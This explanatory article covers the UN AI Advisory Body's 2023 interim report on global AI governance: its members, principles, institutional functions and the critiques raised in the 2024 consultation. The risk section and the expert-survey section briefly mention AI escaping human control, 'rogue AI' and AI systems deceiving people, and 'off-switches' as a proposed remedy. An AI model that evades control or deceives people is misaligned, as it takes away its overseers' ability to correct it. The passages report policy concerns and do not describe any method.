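# The UN AI Advisory Body's Interim Report of December 2023, "Governing AI for Humanity"

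## Who wrote the interim report, and what problem did it describe?

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) is a report of about thirty pages on how countries might use shared rules, standards and institutions to steer the way companies and governments build and use AI. The 39 experts on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023, published it as an interim report on 21 December 2023. The final report followed in September 2024. In the interim report, they argued that the world had a "global governance deficit", a lack of inclusive, coordinated and accountable international rules on AI. They proposed five guiding principles and seven institutional functions to address it, but left open what kind of institution should carry these out.

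### From proposal to publication

Guterres had first proposed such a group three years earlier, in the UN's *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). According to *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the group would advise on AI that is trustworthy, safe and consistent with human rights, and would offer a place to share good practice. Its members would include UN member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. The body Guterres set up in 2023 was instead made up of individuals serving in a personal capacity, so no government or company formally had a seat.

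The search for members closed on 31 August 2023. In the public call, the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretariat let people nominate themselves and promised to judge them on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute". Twenty-eight civil society organisations objected to the procedure in a letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They complained that three weeks left no time for networks of groups to agree on joint candidates, and that the UN had published no criteria for "suitability". They also disliked the call's statement that the body "may" include civil society. They asked the UN to allow six more weeks and publish the nominations.

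UN sources differ on the number of nominations. The secretariat's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2024), give "1,800+ nominees from 128 countries", while the UN elsewhere gives "over 2,000 nominations". Both could be right, since one person can receive several nominations. The Secretary-General was formally responsible for choosing among the nominees, but a senior UN official told TIME that his technology envoy's office did so in practice, with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO (Henshall, 2023, *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*).

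The terms of reference, an annex to the interim report, provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary". (An earlier UN notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, had given the number as up to 32 experts.) The body would sit for one year, with a possible extension, and donors would fund it outside the regular UN budget. It had to give the Secretary-General and the member states a first report, with "a high-level analysis of options", by 31 December 2023. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could recommend the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI, but did not have to. Whether the members would propose one became clear only in that final report. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

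The UN Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a project document from November, records some of the funding, with a budget of $357,581. Almost three quarters of it was for bringing the members to New York for a meeting on 7–8 December. Up to $63,317 was for help with the interim report, including consultants to do research and help draft it.

Guterres announced the body on 26 October 2023, and it first met online the next day. A week later he told the UK's AI Safety Summit that its first task was to examine which models of technology governance had worked in the past, as GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023) reported. The members split into five working groups, which covered opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. They published the interim report exactly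 eight weeks after the launch.

At a press meeting in Davos in January 2024, co-chair James Manyika said the body had held 400 meetings "by one count", according to the UN's transcript. The secretariat's slides list about 40 working group meetings, so the figure of 400, if correct, must include many other meetings. Another member, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, recalled that some colleagues had wanted to "put a marker down" immediately because they feared nobody would otherwise care about the report. She had argued for modesty because a group could hardly claim after six weeks to know how to govern AI globally. Her side prevailed, and the interim report proposes no institution.

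### The members

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Going by the job titles in the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), fifteen members worked at universities or research institutes and nine held public posts, including a minister from the United Arab Emirates and a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court. Five worked for technology companies: Manyika; Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI; Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony; and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The remaining ten came mostly from foundations, campaign groups and consultancies, and included Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, whose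 office housed the secretariat. Some members would fit more than one category.

The group had twenty women and nineteen men. Twelve members came from Europe (including Russia), twelve from Asia and the Middle East, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and one from New Zealand; the list gives no country for Gill. Guterres described the group as half from the global North and half from the global South (the usual shorthand for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), which roughly matches the countries listed. But Manyika is listed under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania, Rajani under India and Crampton under New Zealand, and all four worked for companies based in the United States. Members' nationalities therefore don't show how balanced the group was by employer, which matters when the complaint is that a few firms in a few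 countries hold most of the power over AI.

Before the launch, reporters asked the UN whether the company executives had a conflict of interest. The official whom Henshall quoted answered that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting the various interests together on the table. Campaigners had raised a related worry earlier in IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*, predicting that large technology companies would come to dominate a different planned UN body, which would cover digital governance broadly. The official's answer is rather weak, because opposing interests can cancel out only if they carry similar weight in the room, and it doesn't explain how the UN would ensure that. The members later set a stricter standard for any future global institution, saying it should earn public trust "including by preventing conflicts of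 interest".

According to a note in the annex, the text represents "a majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirmed broad agreement with the findings, but their employers did not endorse them. There are no recorded votes or dissenting opinions, so readers cannot attribute a given sentence to Murati or Schaake, or tell how close any point came to being rejected. In Davos, Manyika described some of the disagreements. He said members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI and worried mainly about being excluded from it. Some members wanted to start from long-term risks and others from present ones, but he said that dispute did not last long.

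### The global governance deficit

The first problem the UN AI Advisory Body described was that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states control the development of AI and reap its rewards, while the harms fall unevenly. The members warned that even if people used AI only for good, the benefits might reach only "a club of the rich". David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, saw this disparity of power as the basic problem that the report proposes to solve through global governance (Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*).

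The members explained the concentration by unequal access to what they called enablers, the things a country needs in order to build or use AI. The enablers that drive AI development are data, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. Only well-resourced states and large technology companies have all three, and in 2023 specialised chips and top researchers were scarce everywhere. Countries also need more basic things, such as electricity and internet access. The members cited an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, that more than 2.6 billion people still had no access to the internet. Free computing time or a free AI model does little good where electricity is unreliable and broadband is expensive. The "AI divide" is therefore part of an older divide in development, and closing it takes investment in basic infrastructure as well as measures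 specific to AI.

The members looked for precedents in other fields. They saw Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, as an example of how to share benefits quickly. They thought collections of adaptable AI models might work like generic medicines. For the longer term, they imagined a "distributed-CERN", named after the European particle physics laboratory, in which many countries would pool research resources across a network of sites. Openly available models might also reduce the power of the large companies, though the members noted that experts still disagreed about how safe such models were.

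The concern with access led to the least familiar idea in the diagnosis, "missed uses", which are benefits that people forgo or fail to share because they are too cautious about AI. The phrase was not new, as the UN Digital Cooperation Fund had already warned of "misuse and missed use" in November. The example given is schooling. AI tutors raise worries about children's privacy and teachers' control over their work, but hundreds of millions of pupils have no good educational resources, so keeping the technology out may also leave them worse off. The idea treats restraint as something that can do harm, so a government that bans a tool has to count the people who go without it. However, the members gave no method for counting them. They wrote only that there "may be downsides" to holding back in schools, and a principle this loose could support almost any deployment that somebody expects to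 be useful.

The other half of the problem was regulation, which is generally national, while AI systems operate across borders. By late 2023 there were plenty of guidelines, and many used the same words, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. But governments had not agreed on how to put these principles into practice. Some wanted binding law and others voluntary measures, and they did not share a definition of AI. Regulators also understood the technology less well than the companies did, partly because companies kept their systems secret and partly because nobody fully understood how advanced systems behave. The members concluded that governance in many jurisdictions can therefore amount to "self-policing" by those who develop and use AI. They argued that even well-meaning firms, left to police themselves, have little reason to take a long view of risk or to include people in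 the global South.

To find the gaps, the Advisory Body compared nine existing initiatives. Four came from governments or the EU: China's interim measures on AI services, the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and the UK's AI Safety Summit. Four came from groups of states: the Council of Europe's draft AI convention, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI. The ninth entry combined two bodies outside government, the Partnership on AI and the "Foundation Model Forum", apparently a mistake for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Kaye described a global competition to lead AI regulation at the time, and found that only the Council of Europe's draft, among the leading efforts, was expressly founded on international law. The Advisory Body did not publish its comparison, so readers largely cannot check the gaps it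 identified.

"Governing AI for Humanity" argues for a UN role because AI works and is used across borders, and existing initiatives leave out many of the people it affects. The UN is the only forum to which practically every state belongs, and its member states have already accepted the UN Charter and a body of international law that apply to AI. It could therefore turn a "patchwork" of initiatives into a coherent whole. The Advisory Body's members added that the UN "holds no panacea". Guterres said more bluntly in Davos that the UN has "no power and no money", which he called an enormous advantage because it leaves the organisation with no interests of its own to protect. This is a good argument that the UN can speak for more countries than the G7 can, but a weaker one that it could get the few states and companies with most of the power to share it.

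### Risks by who is vulnerable

The members also had to identify the risks that the rules should protect against. They first looked at where risks come from. Some come from technical limits, such as bias or chatbots that invent facts. Others come from people who misuse the technology, for instance to make deepfakes, or from the way people and machines interact, as when users trust a system too much or lose skills to it. But the members judged that compiling a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time" was "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and changes too fast. They found it more useful to group risks into six categories, based on which people, and which things that people hold in common, could be harmed.

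| What is vulnerable | Examples in the interim report |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Manipulation, autonomous weapons, predictive policing, lost opportunities in education and work |
| Groups | Discrimination, isolation of communities, effects on children, the elderly and people with disabilities |
| Society | Disinformation, damage to elections and courts, military and police uses, loss of cultural diversity |
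| Economy | Concentration of power, technological dependency, both overuse and underuse of AI |
| (Eco)systems | Financial instability, risk to critical infrastructure, strain on the climate and natural resources |
| Values and norms | Ethical, moral, social and cultural values; legal norms |

The scheme is likely to stay current longer than a list of technical hazards. A new kind of model can make such a list out of date within months, but children and power grids remain vulnerable whatever the model. The scheme's drawbacks are that the same hazard can appear twice, as autonomous weapons do under individuals and under society, and that it doesn't rank the entries by likelihood or severity. The members called it an initial categorisation, which they would develop into a framework for assessing risk. In the meantime, they invoked the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which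 holds that scientific uncertainty about a risk does not justify inaction.

This scheme is poorly suited to harms that would affect everyone at once, and none of its six categories covers humans losing control of AI, though two paragraphs elsewhere in the main text address that subject. In paragraph 29, the UN AI Advisory Body noted a debate over "red lines" and endorsed one, that machines should not autonomously target and harm human beings. It saw credible evidence that armies were making more use of systems with autonomous functions, and thought a new arms race might well be under way. It reported that many jurisdictions regard real-time biometric surveillance by the police as an unacceptable risk, but did not take a position itself. It also recorded "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility of an existential threat to humanity, and added that people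 dispute whether and how to assess such threats.

Paragraph 70 warns that AI could ease access to weapons of mass destruction and help attackers strike critical infrastructure. The members also did not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control", which they thought could be more dangerous still, but they gave no probability and described no mechanism. They concluded from all these dangers that the world needs a global capacity to monitor, report and respond quickly to threats to international stability.

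The one firm red line had no means of enforcement. Among other questions, the members consulted on what threshold should identify a red line, perhaps by analogy with the ban on human cloning, and how anyone would police it.

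## What did the five principles and seven functions say?

The UN AI Advisory Body worked out what a global system for governing AI should do before considering what kind of organisation should do it, an approach it called "form follows function". The guiding principles are standards that any new institution should meet, and the institutional functions are tasks for one institution or a network of them.

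### Lessons from existing institutions

The members began by reviewing what international institutions already do. They looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for ways to build scientific consensus, and to the UN agencies for civil aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and telecommunications (ITU) for ways to set global standards. They looked to ICAO again, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for monitoring and mutual assurance. They drew on the experience of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, in involving parties other than governments. They also considered how three financial bodies keep commerce moving and deal with systemic risk: SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks; the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering; and the Financial Stability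 Board (FSB). They listed the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs but drew no lesson from it.

The members ruled out copying any of these institutions exactly, because AI has too many uses and affects too many kinds of people and organisations. GPD and ECNL (2024), two civil society organisations, objected that the members had not evaluated how effective the institutions were, or how such models would protect human rights if applied to AI. The complaint is fair, because the members noted that ICAO sets global standards without explaining why governments follow them, which anyone hoping to repeat its success would need to know. Much of the missing detail appeared four months after the interim report in the *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which more than 40 UN entities prepared, partly as a contribution to the Advisory Body's work.

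The members then divided the functions into 15 narrower tasks, or subfunctions, drawing on a survey of research and their unpublished comparison of nine AI initiatives. In September, the United Nations University had tried something similar in its technical note *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which adapted building blocks from existing models of global governance for the body's future members to consider.

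### The five guiding principles

The first guiding principle was that AI governance should include and benefit everyone. All citizens should be able to create their own opportunities with AI, and all countries, "big or small", must be able to take part in governing it. The members thought that allowing participation would not be enough for groups that technology has historically excluded, such as women and gender-diverse people, so they called for corrective steps, including better access and training. They did not say who would pay for these steps, or whether small countries would vote on decisions or only be consulted.

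The second principle, that governments and institutions must govern AI in the public interest, contains the report's firmest commitment on law. The members argued that AI products, like social media before them, can spread quickly across borders, so a rule of "do no harm" is necessary but too narrow. They wanted accountability for the companies that build or control AI and for the organisations that use it. They argued that self-regulation alone could not achieve this, and called for "binding norms enforced by member states consistently". This was a strong statement from a group that included technology executives and had to respect industry prerogatives. It also suits the UN, which has little power of its own, because governments would do the enforcing.

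"Consistently" may be the hardest part to achieve, because a company can avoid a strict government by moving to a lax one. The members did not specify the norms or say whether they should come from a treaty or from national laws that happen to agree. They listed public goals ranging from equity and sustainability to competitive markets and innovation, and wanted governments to consider missed opportunities to use AI, but did not explain how to choose when these goals conflict.

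The third principle ties AI governance to data governance. Rules should protect personal data while "actively facilitating" its use, and governments should encourage data commons, pools of data that many parties may use for public purposes such as climate research, public health and crisis response. Protecting data and facilitating its use can conflict. Health records, for example, are useful to researchers but are also among the most private data people have. The members mentioned "techno-legal arrangements" that would serve both aims, but described none. They also wanted any arrangement to comply with local and regional law, so a data commons spanning several countries would have to satisfy several sets of rules.

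The clearest commitment on institutions comes under the fourth principle, that AI governance must be universal, networked and based on adaptable collaboration among governments, companies and others. The members wanted existing institutions to review their own work in light of AI, but wrote that "this is not enough". They also called for new coordination and supervision functions that cut across fields, and a "new organizational structure" to perform them. They proposed no particular model, so the structure could be anything from a small office to a large agency, and they did not say whether it would supervise governments, companies or other UN bodies.

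The report's two examples of how to involve business also differ greatly. At the ILO, employers' organisations and trade unions help set labour standards on an equal footing with governments, so an AI institution built the same way would give companies a share in decisions. An institution modelled on the UN Global Compact would instead ask companies for voluntary public commitments, as the Compact does.

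The fifth principle grounds AI governance in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the development targets for 2030. A practical advantage is that governments would start from texts they have already accepted. The SDGs, however, are political targets, whereas the Charter and human rights treaties bind the states that joined them. Human rights treaties are also addressed mainly to states, while companies develop most advanced AI. The members did not explain how human rights law would apply to a company's decision to release a model. The UN System later recommended more technical guidance on how to use existing instruments, including human rights law, for AI.

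### The seven institutional functions

The functions are more concrete than the principles. The members expected international organisations, governments and companies to be mainly responsible for them, and civil society and independent scientists to supply evidence and hold the others to account. The table lists the precedents the members named for each function, and how many months they thought each subfunction might take to set up.

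| Function | Precedents named | Subfunctions (months to set up) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | IPCC | Scientific assessment, horizon scanning, risk classification (6–12) |
| 2. Make different countries' rules work together | None; UNESCO and ITU would help | Inclusive participation, convening, international coordination (6–12); policy harmonisation (12–24) |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk frameworks | ICAO, ITU and IMO, in the general review | Standard setting (12–24) |
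| 4. Facilitate the development and use of AI | FATF, SWIFT | Access to benefits, capacity building, standard setting (12–24) |
| 5. Share data, compute and talent | CERN and other scientific collaborations; IAEA | Joint research and development (12–24) |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Central banking, IAEA, World Health Organization (WHO) | Enforcement, stabilisation and response (more than 36) |
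| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | SDG reporting, Universal Periodic Review, World Trade Organization (WTO) | Norm elaboration (24–36); monitoring and verification (more than 36) |

For the first function, the members wanted independent experts to assess the direction and effects of AI, "say every six months", and an observatory to coordinate research on its consequences for work, education, health and security. The IPCC assesses published literature rather than doing its own research, and uses defined terms to state how certain each finding is (IPCC, 2024). Its member governments maintain lists of national experts, which helps give its reports political as well as scientific standing.

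This method would need some changes for AI, because companies hold much of the evidence about advanced systems and never publish it. The members called for arrangements to give researchers access to company information, but did not say why companies would agree. The UN System pointed out that governments created the IPCC only after years of growing political attention to the environment, from a UN conference in 1972 to the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987.

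The "scientific assessment" subfunction is, slightly oddly, a review of AI policies. The "risk classification" subfunction would rate existing and upcoming models on a four-step scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. Rating a model before its release would require even more cooperation from its developer than rating one already released.

The second function is interoperability, which means that countries' AI rules can work together without being identical. A coordinating body would harmonise policies, collect good practices and help governments learn from each other, under a Global AI Governance Framework endorsed at the UN. The framework could, for example, spread the use of human rights impact assessments among AI developers. The members thought the framework might need an international agreement. They wanted to build on the work of UNESCO and the ITU. UNESCO's member states report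 every four years on how they carry out its recommendations, and the ITU had published over 100 AI standards by 2024. ITU standards are generally voluntary unless national law requires them.

The third function also concerns standards. The members suggested forming a network of the new national AI safety institutes to reduce the risk of competing frameworks. They also suggested common measures of AI's electricity and water use. They cautioned against making systems technically compatible without progress on other norms.

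The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the most instructive precedent. Its council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds majority, and member states must comply unless they register disapproval or notify ICAO of differences. Companies can comment but have no vote. ICAO cannot enforce the standards, but US authorities can bar flights from countries that do not meet them, so a country that ignores ICAO may lose business. The UN System warned that this would be hard to repeat with AI. Governments took decades to agree on aviation safety, and a plane may not fly until it meets safety criteria. AI developers release new models rapidly, some of them openly, and countries do not agree on what counts as safe.

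With the fourth function, the members turned from preventing harm to helping people build and use AI, especially in the global South. A startup might benefit from shared standards for labelling data, protocols for testing its product across borders, and clear rules on liability and disputes. The members also saw an urgent need for skills in the public sector. They wrote that all this would require lessons from FATF and SWIFT but didn't say what those lessons were, which makes this the least developed of their comparisons. The function also relies on the same standard-setting subfunction as the third, so it would be difficult to assign the two to separate institutions.

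The fifth function would give academics, social entrepreneurs and civil society groups the data, compute and training to build their own models for the SDGs. This repeats the "distributed-CERN" idea. CERN's 23 member states share costs of more than a billion Swiss francs a year, which few could afford alone, and its founding convention requires it to make its results available to scientists everywhere. The Advisory Body also cited laboratories in molecular biology and nuclear fusion, and the IAEA's work in spreading technology. It wanted companies to promise publicly to use AI for the greater good, as in the Global Compact.

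Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three, according to Stanford figures that the UN System cited. The cost of correcting this imbalance depends on the aim. The UN System estimated that training a language model with 65 to 170 billion parameters (a measure of size) could cost $2.4 million to $4 million, well under one percent of CERN's annual budget. But in *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) expected leading laboratories to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on future models. The members did not say whether they wanted modest models for public purposes or a rival to the leading companies, and a rival would need a far larger institution.

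The sixth function deals with threats to international stability, such as attacks on infrastructure or AI that escapes control. The members suggested a "techno-prudential model", a term borrowed from banking. Ordinary bank supervision checks whether each bank is sound, while macroprudential policy aims to limit systemic risk, which the FSB's *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* defines as the risk of widespread disruption to financial services. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, macroprudential policy has three intermediate objectives: to build up buffers that banks can draw on after a shock, to restrain financial booms, and to reduce the weaknesses that arise when banks depend on each other or are exposed to the same risks.

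Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had proposed the AI version in their August 2023 essay. Bremmer, a political scientist, joined the Advisory Body two months later, and Suleyman led the AI company Inflection. Their Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the FSB, would pool expertise to prevent AI crises or respond to them. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page explanation from Bremmer's consultancy, says such governance sits "above" geopolitics because everyone would recognise its importance.

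The interim report includes neither the board nor the power to remove models. The members wrote only that a techno-prudential model could bring together national frameworks and must respect human rights. The banking analogy works well for one kind of danger. If many hospitals and power companies relied on the same AI model, a single flaw could affect them all at once, much as a fall in prices hurts every bank that holds the same assets. The analogy is less helpful on remedies, because a regulator can make banks hold more capital, but the members named no equivalent for AI developers. They listed "off-switches" among the subfunctions but did not indicate who would control them.

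For reporting, the members looked to the IAEA and the WHO. They cited the IAEA's practices of "mutual reassurance" on nuclear safety and security, rather than the safeguards it is best known for. Under safeguards, the agency verifies that states comply with legally binding agreements and can report violations to the Security Council. Mutual reassurance depends more on states sharing information and reviewing each other's work. The WHO's disease surveillance helps governments learn of outbreaks elsewhere in time to act. Similar surveillance could warn governments of an AI failure or attack before it spread, but the company running the AI system would often know first, so a scheme that relied on governments alone could miss many incidents.

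The members were more cautious about compliance, the seventh function. They could not "rule out" that the world would need binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and thought non-binding norms might meet some of that need. A press release on the day of publication went further than the report, listing "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). The report's second principle does call for binding norms, but it has member states enforce them, and the members did not decide whether there should also be global enforcement.

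The precedents for this function range from mild to fairly strong. In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine each other's human rights records, and governments also report on their progress towards the SDGs. Both rely largely on publicity and pressure from other governments. The WTO's system for settling trade disputes can go further and authorise retaliation against a state that breaks the rules. The Advisory Body's members did not choose among these precedents. They wrote that the UN should not try to be the "sole arbiter" of AI governance, but that it had a unique legitimacy to develop norms in certain fields, such as international security.

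### Hardness and the timetable

The members also arranged the functions in a diagram by "institutional hardness", from horizon scanning at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. They did not define the term, as critics later noticed. The most natural reading, that harder functions constrain governments and companies more, fits only the ends of the scale, since a shared assessment obliges nobody to act, while an inspection might. In the middle, sharing data and computing power ranks as harder than harmonising safety standards, although it would mostly cost money. The members may have meant something else, such as how much organisation each function needs.

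"Governing AI for Humanity" estimates how long each of the 15 subfunctions would take to set up. Six, mainly research, regular meetings and coordination, would take 6–12 months. Another five, including capacity building and standard setting, would take 12–24 months, and the negotiation of norms would take 24–36. Enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take more than 36 months. The members gave no starting date and did not explain how they reached the estimates. If work had started when the report was published, those last three would not be in place before late December 2026.

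This order is politically realistic, because governments share information more readily than they accept inspections. But it fits poorly with the members' warnings. They wanted a rapid global response to grave threats, but allowed more than three years to set it up. Horizon scanning would give some earlier warning. Incident reporting is part of the sixth function's title but has no subfunction. The closest match is information sharing, which the members placed under enforcement, so it would also come later.

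The text, diagram and table of subfunctions also contradict each other in places. The text and diagram place liability rules under the fourth function, but the table places them under enforcement, which could delay them by a year or more. Enforcement comes under emergency response rather than compliance. The text refers to the fourth principle for human rights, which are in the fifth principle. The contents page omits the sharing of open-source models from the fifth function's title.

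Most of these look like slips in a report that the members finished in eight weeks, but the confusion over the sixth function is more serious. Its title in the text covers risk monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response, but its label in the diagram is "reporting and peer review". A government could easily accept letting states comment on each other's reports but refuse to give an international body emergency powers, and it could not tell from the interim report which it would be endorsing.

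## What did the 2024 consultation and outside critics say?

The UN AI Advisory Body spent the first eight months of 2024 gathering reactions and expert opinion for its final report. Campaigners, companies and researchers often disagreed, for instance about whether the body had given too much or too little weight to existential risk. But several critics shared the complaint that the body had identified concentrated power as a problem without proposing a way to reduce it.

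### How the consultation worked

In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body set a deadline of 11:59 pm New York time on 31 March 2024 for written comments. People had to use an online form, which the secretariat offered only in English. The secretariat apologised for this and blamed a lack of time and resources, according to *Interim Report*, a notice from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The form had six fields, for opportunities, risks, guiding principles, institutional functions, other comments on governance and anything else.

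Each field of the consultation form was limited to 3,000 characters, or less than 500 words. Joanna Bryson, in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response she wrote with her student Barbora Bromová, used exactly 3,000 in one field and worried that the form might count them differently. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, had to split its answers across different fields. The form was only in English, which fit poorly with the Advisory Body's first guiding principle, inclusion. Tim Davies (2024), in *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, focused on that principle and argued that putting it into practice requires institutional arrangements.

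The consultation form had no separate field for the interim report's question about what should count as a red line. The Advisory Body's members later partly answered it in a footnote to the final report, writing that red lines would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted them and somebody monitored compliance.

The UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also reported 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects, with more than 500 participants. Its annex, however, lists 19 sessions between 29 March and 24 May, including three on peace and security.

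The members counted more than 40 other meetings and events, and a second annex lists 47. It labels 15 as European and only two as African, though one of the European events was a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union. It labels another ten as "global", so the imbalance may be smaller than it looks. eTrade for all's launch notice, *Final Report*, gives a total of more than 50 sessions, and over 2,000 participants in the whole consultation.

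Governments had other ways to comment, including three briefings for member states between January and April. The secretariat also asked international organisations for their views, and the OECD (2024) sent its input on the day of the deadline.

### The survey of experts

At the members' request, the technology envoy's office surveyed experts from 13 to 25 May 2024 for the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The UN AI Advisory Body reported answers from 348 people in 68 countries. The office had invited people from its own and the members' networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then added others whom early respondents recommended. The sample was therefore not random, so the percentages describe the respondents rather than AI experts in general. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, and about a fifth were from the United States.

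Survey respondents rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The largest shares were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information (78%), states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%), inequality arising from control over AI (74%) and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups (72%). The only two harms that concerned fewer than half were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as escaping human control or deceiving people (42%), and unintended interactions among several systems, such as a sudden market crash (38%).

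The question covered only the period to late 2025, so a respondent could fear losing control of AI in 2035 and still answer "not concerned". The result therefore does not show that respondents considered loss of control a minor risk. The survey is better evidence that people in different positions worry about different things. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and respondents from outside the Western group were noticeably more concerned than Western ones about autonomous actions. The members took such differences as a reason to include more people when defining shared risks.

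### Would common rules reduce concentrated power?

In a critique published in February 2024, David Kaye agreed that concentrated power was a problem but doubted that interoperability was the solution. He could not see what a country with its own approach to data protection would gain from making its rules work with those of a country that takes a very different approach. Multinational companies would gain predictability. Kaye suggested that diverse regulation might itself be an answer to concentrated power, and said that the Advisory Body's members should explain what human rights or development purpose harmonisation serves.

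Derechos Digitales went further and asked the members to delete every reference to legal interoperability until its implications were clearer. The group argued that each state should be free to keep an AI product out of its market, impose extra obligations on companies, tax them or apply antitrust law. It also wanted the members to oppose trade agreements that restrict this freedom. Bryson thought the fear of fragmentation was exaggerated, because companies will not serve very small markets, which gives countries a reason to harmonise their rules in groups. She saw the danger in oversized companies pushing for a single global jurisdiction resembling the one where they had grown too powerful.

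In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body kept interoperability as a goal but explained it better. The members argued that common ground would prevent a regulatory "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. They added that small companies in developing countries had complained about the cost of inconsistent standards, which partly answers Kaye's suspicion that only multinationals benefit. They also wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI would be "impossible and undesirable".

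Derechos Digitales had also warned of a race to the bottom, but thought that pressure for common rules would cause it. The disagreement is largely about whether common rules would still let countries adopt stricter ones. The members promised that their proposals on data would leave national data protection law intact, but did not promise the same for AI rules in general.

Kaye also found it "puzzling" that the interim report did not mention competition policy, the usual legal tool against concentrated economic power. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, similarly asked in its submission, *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), for action on market concentration rather than just a description of it. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2024), an international network of civil society groups, asked for specific measures against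 concentrated knowledge and power.

The members replied that antitrust "remains" a matter for national and regional authorities, though they suggested it as a subject for UN policy workshops. This is a reason for the UN not to enforce competition law itself, but it doesn't explain why the members could not recommend that governments use it. They also did not take up Bryson's proposal for a global tax on the largest fortunes. They mentioned the recent deal on a global minimum tax only as a sign that countries can act together on difficult subjects.

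Research ICT Africa's *RIA provides feedback on the UN’s interim report on AI governance* supports the interim report's diagnosis and adds that the Advisory Body's members should do more to explain what drives inequality and exploitation. The institute wanted "redress and redistribution". The members later proposed a global AI fund, which would redistribute some resources, but they justified it on grounds of fairness and common interest, not as compensation for past harm.

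### Human rights and a seat at the table

The interim report's fifth principle is based on human rights law, yet the report never mentions the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). Kaye, who had worked on AI and human rights for the UN, called this omission "glaring". He pointed out that the office was among the UN's most poorly resourced institutions and wanted it to have a central role in dealing with harm from AI. He also regretted the absence of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states must do about harm caused by companies and what companies should do to prevent it.

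Derechos Digitales wanted human rights to be the first principle and to apply to all the others. The group called for human rights impact assessments, with public participation, at every stage of an AI system's life, and for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. AlgorithmWatch proposed testing whether an AI system is necessary and proportionate before anyone adopts it, including whether a simpler system that uses less energy could do the same job.

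The Advisory Body accepted much of this in general terms. Its members wrote in the final report that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" and that this commitment applied to all their recommendations, and they cited the guiding principles on business. They named OHCHR as a possible source of staff for a new UN AI office and as a participant in work on standards, a much smaller role than the central one Kaye had proposed. They did not adopt the moratorium or the general requirement for impact assessments, although a box on children records a proposal for child impact assessments. The five principles stayed in the same order, with human rights fifth.

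Critics also called for wider participation in decisions. Kaye wanted civil society groups, academics and technical experts to be accredited members of AI governance forums, with the right to chair them. Derechos Digitales asked for hybrid meetings and easier access to UN decisions, and warned against "tokenist" displays of diversity. APC wanted women and people of diverse genders to help design and govern AI as well as benefit from it. The members held a deep dive on gender and proposed that companies and civil society contribute to part of each UN policy dialogue. But states would lead the other part, and the members did not say that anyone else could chair it.

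### Hype and the balance of risks and benefits

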